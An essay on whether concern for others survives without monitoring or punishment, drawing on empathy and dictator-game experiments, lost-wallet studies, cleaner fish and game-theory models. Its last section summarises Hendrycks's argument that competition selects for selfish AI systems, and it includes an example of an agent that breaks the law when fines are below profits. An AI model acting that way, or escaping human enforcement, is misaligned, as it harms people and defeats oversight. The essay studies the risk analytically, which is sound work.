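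The obvious test would be to compare believers with atheists. If fear of God explains the results, atheists should stop helping when refusal is secret, whatever they feel. Other experiments have tested whether reminders of God make people more generous. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had people unscramble sentences and then divide $10 with a stranger. Those whose sentences contained religious words such as "divine" gave $4.22 on average, and the others gave $1.84. But Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough tried to repeat this in 2015 with a preregistered study of about 650 people and found no reliable effect. A weak response to reminders doesn't prove that nobody fears God's judgement, because a believer may have it in mind all the time.

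### Whether they were following a rule

A participant who had internalised a norm of helping the needy would also have helped in secret, though she would be neither an egoist nor an altruist. Batson called the desire to uphold a moral principle principlism, and in 2011 he wrote that he knew of no clear evidence that anyone has it as an ultimate goal, or that nobody does. People also internalise many norms that are not moral principles, so the list of rival explanations is very long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of altruism have not even begun to rule them out.

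A 1995 experiment by Batson is stronger evidence against this rival explanation than that verdict suggests. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on the waiting list of a charity that tried to improve such children's lives. They could move her to the front, ahead of children who were needier or had waited longer. A third of those who had listened objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. Like most people, the participants thought that jumping the queue was unfair. Empathy therefore led them to favour one child at the expense of others rather than follow the norm of fairness more closely.

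A defender of the norm explanation can still say that the participants were obeying some other rule, such as "do what you can for the person in front of you". But a rule that covers only people whose feelings they had imagined, and that overrides any rule about fairness, is hard to distinguish from caring about a particular child.

Some helping may not come from any desire. In 2015 Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett distinguished goal-directed behaviour from two simpler systems, a habit system that repeats what has been rewarded in a person's own past and another that repeats what worked for the person's ancestors. Cole, who leaves a basket because his father did, is acting from habit. Habit could explain everyday politeness in private, but it does not easily explain why students joined an unfamiliar programme to befriend Janet or offered to take someone else's shocks.

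### Money that nobody can trace

In the dictator game, an economics experiment, one person receives money and decides how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say and can't retaliate. In a 2011 review of more than 600 versions of the game, Christoph Engel found that dictators gave 28% of the money on average. About 36% of dictators gave nothing, and 17% split the money equally.

In most of these games the recipient didn't know who the dictator was, but the experimenter did. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe, Keith Shachat and Vernon Smith ran a double-blind version, in which the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what either. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room, removed any ten of the 20 pieces of paper inside, sealed the envelope and dropped it in a box. All the envelopes were then equally thick. Most had started with ten $1 bills and ten blank slips, but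 a couple had held only blank slips, so an envelope without money didn't prove that its dictator had kept any. About 64% of the dictators left the stranger nothing, and only about 8% left $4 or more. In an earlier experiment with the same sum and no such precautions, about a fifth had left nothing.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In 2012, Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder varied only whether the experimenter could know what each person chose, and found that it made no difference. Hoffman and colleagues' procedure also made dictators think hard about secrecy, which may have led them to suppose they were expected to have something to hide.

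The recipient's need matters at least as much. In 1996 Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman ran double-blind dictator games in which the recipient was either another student or the American Red Cross. Dictators gave the student about 10% of their money and the Red Cross about 30%. People acting from a habit like Cole's would have given the same to both. In most dictator games the giver knows only that the recipient is probably another student, so these games don't fairly test whether people care about those in trouble.

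Some of the apparent generosity in these games comes from a wish not to disappoint the recipient. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, and guaranteed that the recipient would then never hear of it. Leaving gave the recipient nothing, so a dictator who wanted the recipient to have money would have done better to keep $9 and give $1, and one who wanted only money would have done better to keep all $10. About a third still took the $9. When the recipient would not have known about the game in any case, almost nobody gave up $1 to leave it. This shows that secrecy towards the recipient can matter as much as secrecy towards bystanders.

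### Outside the laboratory

People who know they are in an experiment know that somebody will study what they do, so in 2013 Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a dictator game in Las Vegas on people who didn't know they were in one. A man approached someone waiting at a bus stop, said he was late for the airport and had no time to cash in his casino chips, and handed over $20 worth of them. A stranger, also working for the researchers, stood nearby. In one version the man added that the two could share the chips however the participant liked. None of them gave the stranger anything. Participants shared as people do in laboratories only when they learned that they were in an experiment.

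Nobody in the Las Vegas study gave any money, but the following year Jan Stoop reported a natural field experiment in the Netherlands in which people who didn't know they were being studied were as generous as participants who did. The results may differ because the Las Vegas stranger showed no sign of needing money, and because casino winnings may feel like one's own good luck. Together, the two studies suggest that people who think nobody is watching don't hand out money to whoever is standing nearby, but may still be generous when the situation gives them a reason.

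Researchers also tested whether people behave differently when they see only an image of eyes. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler found that dictators gave more often when the computer screen displayed a pair of stylised eyes. The next year Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that colleagues at a British university put nearly three times as much money for coffee and tea into an unsupervised honesty box in weeks when the price list carried a photograph of eyes instead of flowers. If a picture can have this effect, people who give anonymously may do so only because they can't help feeling watched.

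Later evidence has mostly removed this reason for doubt. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses, each covering more than two dozen experiments, and found no effect of images of eyes on how much people gave or on how many gave anything. Keith Dear and colleagues did conclude in 2019 that these images reduce antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft by about a third, so they may deter bad behaviour better than they encourage kindness. Being seen by real people does affect behaviour, as the Californian electricity customers showed.

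### Lost wallets

In 2019, Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Lukas Zünd reported the largest test of private honesty. Assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet outside, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving a name. The wallets were transparent cases containing a shopping list, a key and the business cards of a made-up owner. Some also contained local currency worth about $13. The researchers then checked whether anyone emailed the owner.

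Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The difference went in the same direction in 38 of the 40 countries. In Britain, Poland and the United States the researchers also tried about $94:

| Wallets in the three countries | Reported |
|---|---|
| No money | 46% |
| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

Neither economists nor ordinary people expected this, and a fixed weight on the owner's payoff can't explain it. Let returning the wallet be worth b to the owner, apart from the money, and take c in trouble from the finder. With an amount m inside, the finder should return it when

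α(b + m) > (1 − α)(c + m).

Each extra dollar adds α to the left side and 1 − α to the right. More money in the wallet should therefore make the finder less likely to return it, unless he values the owner at least as much as himself (α of 1/2 or more).

Cohn and colleagues explained the rise by people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. That motive operates even when nobody else would know, but it is closer to Emma's desire to keep a norm than to Ames's concern for a hungry household. It also fits Dunn, who wants to avoid feeling bad about himself.

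In the same three countries, employees were about 9 percentage points less likely to report a wallet with money if it had no key. A key is valuable to the owner but worthless to a stranger, so it raises b without changing the finder's temptation. The difference therefore measures how much employees responded to what the owner would lose.

The wallet handovers were not necessarily secret, since colleagues or customers might have seen them. The researchers found little sign that cameras or witnesses made a difference. But dealing with lost property may be part of an employee's job, so a clerk who emails the owner may be following a work routine. People who find a wallet when they are alone on a country road may behave differently.

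### Toddlers

Very young children have had less time to learn what rewards helping brings. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult drop a clothes peg, or fumble at a cupboard door with his hands full, in front of children aged 18 months. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. They seldom did so in control conditions, such as when the adult had thrown the peg down on purpose, so they were responding to what he wanted and not just fetching things. In later experiments, children left a new toy or climbed over obstacles to help, and they helped with no parent in the room.

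Rewards seem to weaken this readiness. In 2008 Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a toy for helping, and these children later helped less than those who had received nothing. In 2012 Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured something closer to a motive. Pupils widen with arousal, and two-year-olds' pupils stayed wide when an adult who needed help didn't get it. Their pupils narrowed when they helped the adult and also when somebody else did. So the children didn't seem to need to do the helping themselves or get credit for it.

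The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that none of these studies controls for selfish motives as carefully as Batson's do. The children may have wanted approval, since their parents may have smiled at every previous good deed. The best counterargument is that children don't appear to manage their reputations skillfully until some years later. Even so, early rewards could have taught an 18-month-old to want others to succeed, as military life taught the soldier to care about his comrades.

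In a 2009 reply to a reader on the National Humanities Center site, Batson wrote that helping by children and other primates is probably not based on empathy. If so, either the helping isn't altruistic, which he thought very plausible, or altruism has some other source, which he thought worth exploring. Fetching a peg takes a toddler only a few seconds, so experiments that test this kind of helping can't show how strong the motive is.

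### How much, toward whom and at what price

How much people still help in secret depends heavily on what is at stake and for whom. Secrecy did not measurably reduce help from students who had thought about Janet's loneliness. In Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind game, the share of people who gave anything fell from about four fifths to about a third. People emailed the owners of about half of the lost wallets that contained money. In the Las Vegas experiment, nobody gave anything.

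The people who benefit are mainly those who visibly need help and have the helper's attention. Batson raised empathy for Elaine by making her seem similar to the helper, but similarity isn't required. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes an experiment in which Kayla was a student, a small child, a dog or a puppy, depending on the version. Participants rated their empathic concern from 1 to 7. The student, who was most like them, got 4.25, the puppy 4.84, the dog 5.22 and the child 5.42. Batson thinks that concern for strangers may be an extension of parental feeling, in which case helplessness attracts it. That would fit with kin selection, which relies on cues. Such concern would also miss people who need help but don't look as if they do, and people whom nobody has described in any detail.

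People made modest sacrifices in these experiments, giving up some hours, a few dollars or the effort of an email. They took mild shocks for a stranger they could walk away from, but mostly refused painful ones. Experiments that offered thousands of dollars would be more informative, but few researchers can afford them.

If people still help in secret, Burke's motive can't explain it, provided they believe the help is secret and don't believe in an unseen judge. They might still be acting from Dunn's dread of guilt, a desire to follow a norm, or habit. Tests of escape count against Dunn's explanation, and the case of Sheri Summers counts against rule-following, so terminal concern is the best explanation for what some people do when they feel empathy. It doesn't explain well why people returned the wallets containing $94, and it may not explain most anonymous giving.

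Nearly all of these experiments also lasted less than an hour or two, and the participants then went home to friends, employers and neighbours who could still notice and respond to their behaviour. Slote asks whether concern for others fades once the rewards that sustained it are gone for good. Answering this would require studying people who have lived without those rewards for years.

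## What happens when one party can no longer be watched or punished

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who served the king of Lydia and found a gold ring on a corpse. The shepherd discovered that turning the ring's setting towards his palm made him invisible. He then became one of the king's messengers, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne.

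Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had a ring like that of Gyges, which made its wearer invisible, they would do the same things. People would praise a just man who never used his ring, but only because they feared being wronged themselves, and privately they would think him a fool.

Enforcement requires both detection and punishment. The ring removed only the chance of detection, but the shepherd used it to become king. After that nobody could punish him, and he no longer needed the ring.

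At the end of the *Republic*, Socrates answers that justice is good for a just man's soul whether or not he has the ring. That gives people a reason to be just. But Glaucon also predicted how people would act with the ring, which depends on what they care about.

### How much concern is needed

The following condition is only an illustration, but it shows how concern and enforcement combine. Let p be the chance that others detect a refusal to help, and L the loss they then impose. Refusing saves c but brings an expected loss of pL, so an agent who helps is worse off by c − pL, while the recipient gains b. An agent that puts weight α on the recipient and 1 − α on itself helps if

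αb ≥ (1 − α)(c − pL).

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and L = 2, and a village gradually loses its ability to see who shares fish.

| | p = 0.8, so pL = 1.6 | p = 0.2, so pL = 0.4 | p = 0, so pL = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α needed to help** | None | About 0.17 | 0.25 |
| **Burke (α = 0)** | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| **A neighbour with α = 0.2** | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| **Ames (α = 0.3)** | Helps | Helps | Helps |

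In the first column, refusing to share loses more than it saves, so even Burke shares. The last column also applies to a man who always acts in full view but cannot be punished, because pL is zero if either p or L is zero.

Dunn, who cares only about his own comfort, helps in all three columns if guilt would feel at least as bad to him as losing 1. But power may let him avoid the guilt, as a king can by staying away from the people he neglects.

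The amount of concern needed also depends on b and c, and power can change both. The neighbour with α = 0.2 refuses in the last column, but he would help without enforcement if b were at least four times c. If he became so rich that a basket of fish meant nothing to him, he might give generously out of the same modest concern. But c also includes whatever he gives up by not taking advantage of others. For a man who could seize his neighbour's boat, c includes the value of the boat. If it is worth as much to him as to its owner, he needs an α of 0.5 to leave it alone.

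### What selection can see

When pL is 1.6, everyone in the table behaves the same way and gets the same material payoff. Selection then can't favour or remove concern for others, so the average α may drift by chance. People in a village with strict enforcement can therefore behave well for centuries while their motives change unnoticed.

When monitoring lapses, selection can act on the difference between Ames and Burke. Suppose one encounter in 20 goes unwatched and people can tell which one. Ames helps even then, so he loses an average of 0.05 more per encounter than Burke. If partners meet at random and can't see each other's motives, nothing makes up for this loss. If payoffs are counted in offspring, and everyone has about 10 offspring and one encounter in a lifetime, people like Ames would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 1,800 generations.

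Burke gains this advantage only if he can tell when monitoring has lapsed. If he knows only that it fails one time in 20, he still expects to lose 1.52 by refusing, so he helps every time and selection again has no difference in behaviour to act on. Unpredictable monitoring therefore protects hidden concern better than monitoring with known gaps, even if both fail equally often.

Weak concern can survive these lapses, as it did in the models with hidden preferences, because the neighbour with α = 0.2 refuses when nobody is watching, just as Burke does. Many people in such a population could end up with an α just below 0.25. Their concern would show only if someone needed help badly enough or if helping became easier. If others can see α, as in the models of preference evolution, they can offset the losses by rewarding people who care, but only while those people still need something from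 them.

### Rising temptation

Power can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its concern for others, because it increases what the agent can gain by defecting. Salahshour and Couzin studied games in which both players face the same payoffs, but their thresholds can be applied to one player at a time. Take an agent with α = 0.15 and a weaker partner who cooperates. With T = 5, R = 4.5 and S = 0, the agent values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and exploiting its partner at 0.85 × 5 = 4.25, so it cooperates. If it becomes powerful enough to get T = 6, it values exploitation at 5.1 and defects, even though its α is still 0.15.

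A much smaller rise in the temptation T would have been enough, since this agent stops cooperating when T reaches about 5.3. The table shows how much concern for the other party the agent would need to keep cooperating at higher values of T.

| Gain from exploiting a cooperator (T) | α needed to keep cooperating |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 0.9 |

The last row is less alarming than it looks. Above T = 9, exploitation gives the pair more in total than cooperation does, so even someone who cared about both equally (α = 0.5) would choose it. In practice, the strong often gain by taking what the weak have, and in those cases S falls as T rises. If T rose to 45 because S fell to −40, the threshold would be about 0.48. In general, an agent with α = 0.5 never exploits a partner when doing so leaves the two of them worse off in total. But very few people care about a stranger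 as much as they care about themselves.

The weaker partner's payoff depends on its own α, which measures how much it cares about the other. With an α of 0.15, it defects once the strong agent does, and both get 1. With an α of 0.4, it keeps cooperating and gets nothing. A strong agent can therefore take more from a weak partner that cares more about it.

Higher temptation also affects which preferences can evolve. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, cooperation evolves only if R exceeds 4 when T = 5, and only if R exceeds 5 when T = 6. If R stayed at 4.5 while T rose from 5 to 6 for everyone, selfish agents would take over a population that had previously sustained cooperation.

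### One lifetime or many generations

Natural selection doesn't act on a king's desires during his lifetime, because he isn't competing with slightly different copies of himself. If his concern for others is α = 0.3 at his coronation, he can go on helping people who have no power over him until he dies, though he may end up with less wealth and fewer descendants. How he treats his subjects depends on whether his concern was strong enough to begin with, whether it lasts, and whether his temptations grow.

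A man's concern for his comrades might not last if rewards had sustained it. Learning can do within one life something like what selection does over generations, and a man who learned to care about his comrades because they were useful to him may care less after years of not needing them. Slote raised this question, and a king is in some ways a better test of it than a soldier who goes home to neighbours.

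Continued selection is a greater threat to concern. Suppose the heirs of the powerful vary in how much they care about the powerless, children resemble their parents, and those who give less away leave more descendants. If helping the powerless reduces a person's offspring from 10 to 9, helpers fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 87 generations.

If the powerful stop competing with one another, selection relaxes, and traits can last a long time. North American pronghorns run much faster than any living predator there. John Byers argued in 1997 that they evolved this speed to escape cheetah-like cats and other predators that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The Mexican cavefish, by contrast, has lost its eyes. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision can use about 15% of a young fish's resting energy, so selection in dark caves probably removed the eyes because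 they wasted energy, not merely because they were no longer useful.

Concern for the powerless can persist if it rarely leads to any sacrifice, as the pronghorn's speed has outlasted the predators it evolved to escape. If it leads to sacrifices that competitors avoid, it tends to be lost, as cavefish lost their eyes. Even without selection, mutations can strengthen or weaken it, depending on their effects. In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations, a mutant's α is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so without selection about three quarters of agents would eventually have an α above 0.25. Real mutations more often damage complex traits than improve them, and nobody knows how they would affect concern.

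### Cleaner fish

Some of the best evidence on unequal power comes from the cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus*, a coral reef fish that eats parasites from the skin of larger fish, which biologists call its clients. *Helping in humans and other animals* (Bshary and Raihani, 2017) explains that cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects a client's skin. A cleaner that sticks to parasites is therefore feeding against its preference. When it cheats by eating mucus, the client visibly jolts.

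Most clients can't exploit a cleaner in return, but they differ in what else they can do:

- Predators can eat a cleaner that cheats them, and cleaners almost never do.
- Clients that visit several cleaning stations swim away and go to a different cleaner next time.
- Clients with access to only one station chase the cleaner.

Clients waiting their turn also watch how a cleaner treats the current client, and invite it to clean them only if it behaves well. Cleaners cooperate more when they are being watched, particularly by clients that can go elsewhere.

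Cleaner fish also respond to each other's power. Males are larger than females, and they punish a female partner that cheats a client they are inspecting together. Females cooperate more with males they don't know, according to *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*. One hypothesis in the study is that males punish unfamiliar females more, because harming a regular partner may reduce the male's own fitness.

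The chance of meeting again also matters. The related species *Labroides bicolor* roams over a large area instead of waiting at a station. In 2010 Jennifer Oates, Andrea Manica and Redouan Bshary reported that these cleaners treated clients better in the parts of their range where they were more likely to meet the same clients again.

Experiments have tested the effects of temptation and the victim's power separately. *Power and temptation cause shifts between exploitation and cooperation* (2013) tested a model in which a cleaner switches between cooperation and exploitation as its temptation and the victim's control over it change. It reported that the threat of ending a meal early was enough to make cleaners eat the food they liked less.

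None of this requires cleaners to care about their clients. Their cooperation depends on what a client can do to them and on what they would gain by cheating it, as Burke's would. A weak party also doesn't need to be able to fight to be treated well, since a small fish that can go to another cleaner can get good treatment from one it can't hurt.

### When partners have unequal resources

Among people, a partner can become too poor to have any influence. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies public goods games in which each player receives an income every round and chooses how much to put into a shared fund. The fund multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the total equally among the players.

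Suppose that two players both have a productivity of 1.6. A player gets back 0.8 for each unit contributed and so loses 0.2, while the other player gains 0.8. Let the rich player's income be X, the poor player's Y, and the chance of another round w. If the rich player stops contributing, he saves 0.2X now, but the poor player can respond by withholding contributions that would have brought him 0.8Y in the next round. Full cooperation is possible only if

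w × 0.8Y ≥ 0.2X, which means X ≤ 4wY.

The condition is the same as for reciprocity, wb ≥ c, except that b now depends on the poor player's income and c on the rich player's. Once the rich player has four times the poor player's income, no threat by the poor player can keep the rich player contributing everything, even if the two will certainly meet again.

How unequal two players can be and still cooperate depends on who is more productive. If the rich player has a productivity of 1.9 and the poor one 1.3, the rich player loses only 0.05 per unit he contributes and can be up to 13 times as rich. If the productivities are reversed, he can be only about 2.7 times as rich. Hauser and colleagues conclude that some inequality can help cooperation when the more productive player has the larger income, but that extreme inequality always prevents it. In their experiment, groups earned the most when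 the richer player was also more productive. Cooperation broke down when the richer player was less productive, and rich players then often matched the amount their partners gave rather than the share of income.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the test in person with 550 people. In each pair, one player had an income of 36 and the other 12. They contributed about 70% of their income when the richer player was more productive, and about 55% when the richer player was less productive. In another game, the group got a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold. Unequal incomes reduced total earnings in that game, regardless of which player was more productive. Players had to agree on how much each should contribute, and the rich and the poor could reasonably disagree about what was fair.

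People still gave more than half their income when the richer player could not be made to give everything. Repeated play can sustain partial contributions without any concern for others, so this doesn't show that the rich players cared about the poor ones.

### Extortion and leadership

In the experiments described earlier, people refused to cooperate fully with extortionate computer programs, and the programs earned less than generous ones did. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player the power to replace the others. A "double player" played a Prisoner's Dilemma with two "single players" for 60 rounds, with T = 50 cents, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0. In one version, a third single player sat out and earned nothing, and every ten rounds the double player could swap an active partner for the inactive one.

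The researchers called a double player an extortioner if he cooperated at least 10% less than his partners but still made it worthwhile for them to cooperate. Only one of the 17 double players who could not replace partners was an extortioner, compared with 13 of the 29 who could.

| Double players with the power to replace partners | Extortioners (13) | Others (16) |
|---|---|---|
| **How often they cooperated** | 37.1% | 51.9% |
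| **How often their partners cooperated** | 59.2% | 51.9% |
| **Their earnings per game** | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| **Their partners' earnings per game** | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Few single players resisted an extortioner, and those who did soon lost their places. The threat of replacement worked because somebody was always waiting to take over from a single player, while the double player couldn't be replaced.

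But a slight majority of the double players didn't exploit their position, although most said afterwards that they knew they had the advantage. The difference of 5 cents per game adds up to about €6 over 120 games, and some may have given up that money because they cared about their partners or about fairness. They weren't especially generous, though, since they cooperated exactly as often as their partners did. If cooperating had no later consequences, a player would need an α of 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator at these payoffs, and matching a partner's behaviour requires much less concern than that.

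Other experiments produced a similar division. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes a game in which one player could demand money from another and punish a refusal. Those with power punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of their partners paid. If players were purely self-interested, they would never punish, so their partners should refuse every demand. In a second game, senior workers systematically exploited junior ones, especially when the juniors knew less than the seniors did.

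In 2015 Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis tested how leaders behave when their followers have no say. Leaders decided what they and their followers would be paid, and some options increased the leader's earnings but reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second study of 240 people, the researchers measured the leaders' honesty and followed their decisions over time. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

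That last result makes it more plausible that leaders who start out caring about others can come to care less. If power only revealed how much leaders had always cared, the honest ones should have remained better than the others. But honesty is not the same as concern for others, and participants held power only briefly in a laboratory, so the study doesn't show what happens over years.

### Deceiving those who understand less

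An agent can also escape enforcement when its motives are hard to discern. If others reward people who care, a selfish agent gains by appearing to care. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models selection on both preferences and the ability to deceive.

Each agent in their model has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. A higher level reduces fitness, for instance because a larger brain needs more energy. When two agents meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. If it does, it sees the other's preferences perfectly and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. The victim chooses the best response to that belief. If there is no deception, both see each other's preferences, and they make choices that neither can improve on by changing only its own.

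Heller and Mohlin find that in nearly all games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays the actions that yield the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas they consider, this means mutual cooperation, which is stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no larger than the effective cost of deception. They define this cost as the fitness lost by being more sophisticated, divided by the probability of deceiving the least sophisticated agents.

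For example, suppose that the extra sophistication reduces fitness by 0.3 and deceives an unsophisticated partner half the time, so the effective cost of deception is 0.6. With T = 5 and R = 4.5, a deceiver gains 0.5 when it succeeds, or 0.25 on average, which is less than the 0.3 it loses. Cooperation is stable, and agents evolve no more sophistication than necessary. If T rises to 6, a deceiver gains 0.75 on average and can invade. No population is then stable, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle between naive cooperation and periods in which agents of different sophistication play inefficiently.

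They offer a second interpretation of the same mathematics, in which an agent's level is its social status. When two agents meet, the one with higher status sometimes subdues the other and dictates its choice. The model is therefore relevant to open domination as well as trickery. In both cases, cooperation becomes unstable as exploitation becomes easier or more rewarding.

The stable outcome depends heavily on agents being able to see each other's preferences when nobody is deceiving. If there is any chance that an agent can't, cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is never stable, however hard it is to deceive. The model also gives deceivers a lot of power, because their victims never learn to distrust a convincing story. Heller and Mohlin expect that sophistication would be less of an advantage if deception were weaker.

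### Stopping to think

A third way to escape enforcement is to notice when it is absent. In 2016 Adam Bear and David Rand modelled agents that could either follow an intuitive response without effort or make the effort to deliberate and learn what kind of encounter they were in. Partners could respond to defection later in a share q of encounters, but not in the rest.

When q was low, selection favoured agents that defected by intuition and never deliberated. When q was high enough, it favoured agents that cooperated by intuition but sometimes deliberated, and defected if they discovered that their partner couldn't respond. Agents never evolved to override a selfish intuition by deliberating, so deliberation only reduced cooperation in this model.

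As with the effort of calculating whether to help, the second type deliberates whenever the effort is less than (1 − q)c. It can resist invasion only if qb > c. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and the effort varies randomly between 0 and 1.

| Share of encounters in which partners can respond (q) | Evolved intuition | How often agents stop to think |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Cooperate | 5% |
| 0.5 | Cooperate | 50% |
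| Below 1/3 | Defect | Never |

An agent that gains power over its peers moves down this table. It can probably also work out more easily what it can get away with, so it deliberates more often even before its intuition changes. Within one lifetime, it may keep the habit of cooperating it learned among equals, but it will often discover that it no longer needs the habit.

This threatens Cole's cooperation more than Ames's. Cole leaves fish out of habit, and once he thinks about it he may see no reason to continue. Ames can work out that nobody will ever punish him and still want the household to eat. Bear and Rand's agents have no concern for others, so the model can't show how deliberation affects someone who does care.

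The general claim that thinking undermines cooperation is also weaker than it first looked. In 2017 Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed that, under different assumptions about how the effort of deliberating varies, selection can also favour agents who defect on impulse and cooperate on reflection. The same year, 21 laboratories repeated an experiment by Rand and his colleagues in which people had contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. The laboratories found almost no difference in contributions, although many participants didn't keep to the time limits.

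### Other reasons for restraint

A strong agent may still have to deal with other strong agents. Adam (2010), in *Competition encourages cooperation*, found that client fish get better service when cleaners compete for them. Likewise, a lord who mistreats his tenants may lose them to another lord. But competition protects the weak only if they can leave and the strong still want them. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* reports that people choose partners for their resources and productivity as well as their willingness to cooperate. The strong may therefore choose one another as partners and treat only one another well.

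Heller and Mohlin reach a similar result. In any stable population in their model, the most sophisticated agents treat one another in the way that maximises their total payoff, but when one of them deceives another agent, it does whatever is best for itself. Peers protect the weak when they care how the weak are treated or when they see that treatment as evidence of how they would be treated themselves. Otherwise they may agree on how to divide what they take from the weak.

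Strong agents may also be unsure how strong they are. If Burke would save 1 by refusing to help but lose 20 if someone could punish him after all, he should help as long as he thinks the chance of punishment is at least 5%. If he would lose 1,000, a chance of one in 1,000 is enough. This uncertainty could restrain a selfish king for years, but each time he gets away with something small, he has a little more evidence that he can get away with more.

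Uncertainty can also make the strong more dangerous. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger, even though both would do better by negotiating. The rival can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the stronger state may prefer to fight while it can still win. Similarly, a king who isn't sure his subjects will stay weak has a reason to disarm them as well as a reason to treat them well.

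Trade gives the strong a different reason to leave the weak alone. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. But the strong party might still gain more by taking than by trading. If trade brings it 1 a year and there is a 95% chance each year that trade can continue, the relationship is worth 20, so trading is better unless it could seize more than 20 at once.

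The gains from trade can disappear if the weak party's work becomes worth less than the land and food it uses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply. Trade also doesn't determine who gets the gains. The extortioners in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment tended to keep the partners who cooperated most and still took the larger share of the earnings.

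The reply that depends most on motives is that agents usually want to keep their values. A king who cares about his subjects has a reason to keep caring, since he would treat them worse if he stopped. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can allow him to revoke. He asks her to promise not to allow it, even if he later begs her to.

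The nobleman's case shows how concern could outlast enforcement, but he needed his wife to hold him to his commitment. Someone whom nobody can hold to a commitment has to rely on himself. Over generations, the same strategy works only if all his heirs share his values, or if the heirs who share them don't have to compete with heirs who don't. Otherwise, selection will favour those who keep the land.

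Wanting to keep one's values does not improve them. Burke would protect his indifference to others as carefully as Ames would protect his concern for them. Villagers who had watched both men closely all their lives would have seen them share their fish equally well, so they could not tell from this which man would be safer as king.

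## Arguments about AI systems that outgrow human enforcement

An AI system could outgrow the people around it far more completely than a king outgrows his subjects, because its owners can copy it, speed it up and run it without rest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make the most influential systems selfish. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. His argument runs as follows:

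1. Selection acts wherever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.
2. AI development meets all three conditions.
3. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, except in special circumstances such as kinship or repeated dealings.
4. Those circumstances won't hold between people and AIs that are much more capable than they are.
5. Competition between companies and between countries will be strong enough to defeat attempts to select for something better.

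The conditions in step 1 come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. They don't require genes, so they can apply to software. Internet Explorer, for example, lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft built its successor on the technology behind Google's Chrome. AI agents vary because companies want them for different jobs, new versions resemble old ones because developers build on what they have, and companies copy whatever works best.

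Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over a typist's job counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a typist is. Selfishness in this sense is the opposite of evolutionary altruism, not of terminal concern for others, so his conclusion is about conduct. It applies to motives only if some motives lead to more copies than others.

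He describes a case where they would. One company tells its agent never to break the law. Another tells its agent to avoid getting caught, but to take the risk if the fine would be smaller than the profit. The second agent, which treats the law as Burke treats the village, has more options, so it earns more and other companies copy it.

How much this matters depends on how long a generation lasts. Selection takes 87 generations to nearly eliminate a trait that reduces copying by a tenth. That would be 20 months at one generation a week, but more than 40 years if developers replaced their models twice a year. Hendrycks imagines generations that last minutes or less, which is possible only if AIs develop their successors without waiting for people.

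For step 5, he points to the shift from programs such as Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that even their developers don't fully understand. That shift shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance, but not that their systems became more selfish.

### Four routes to helping

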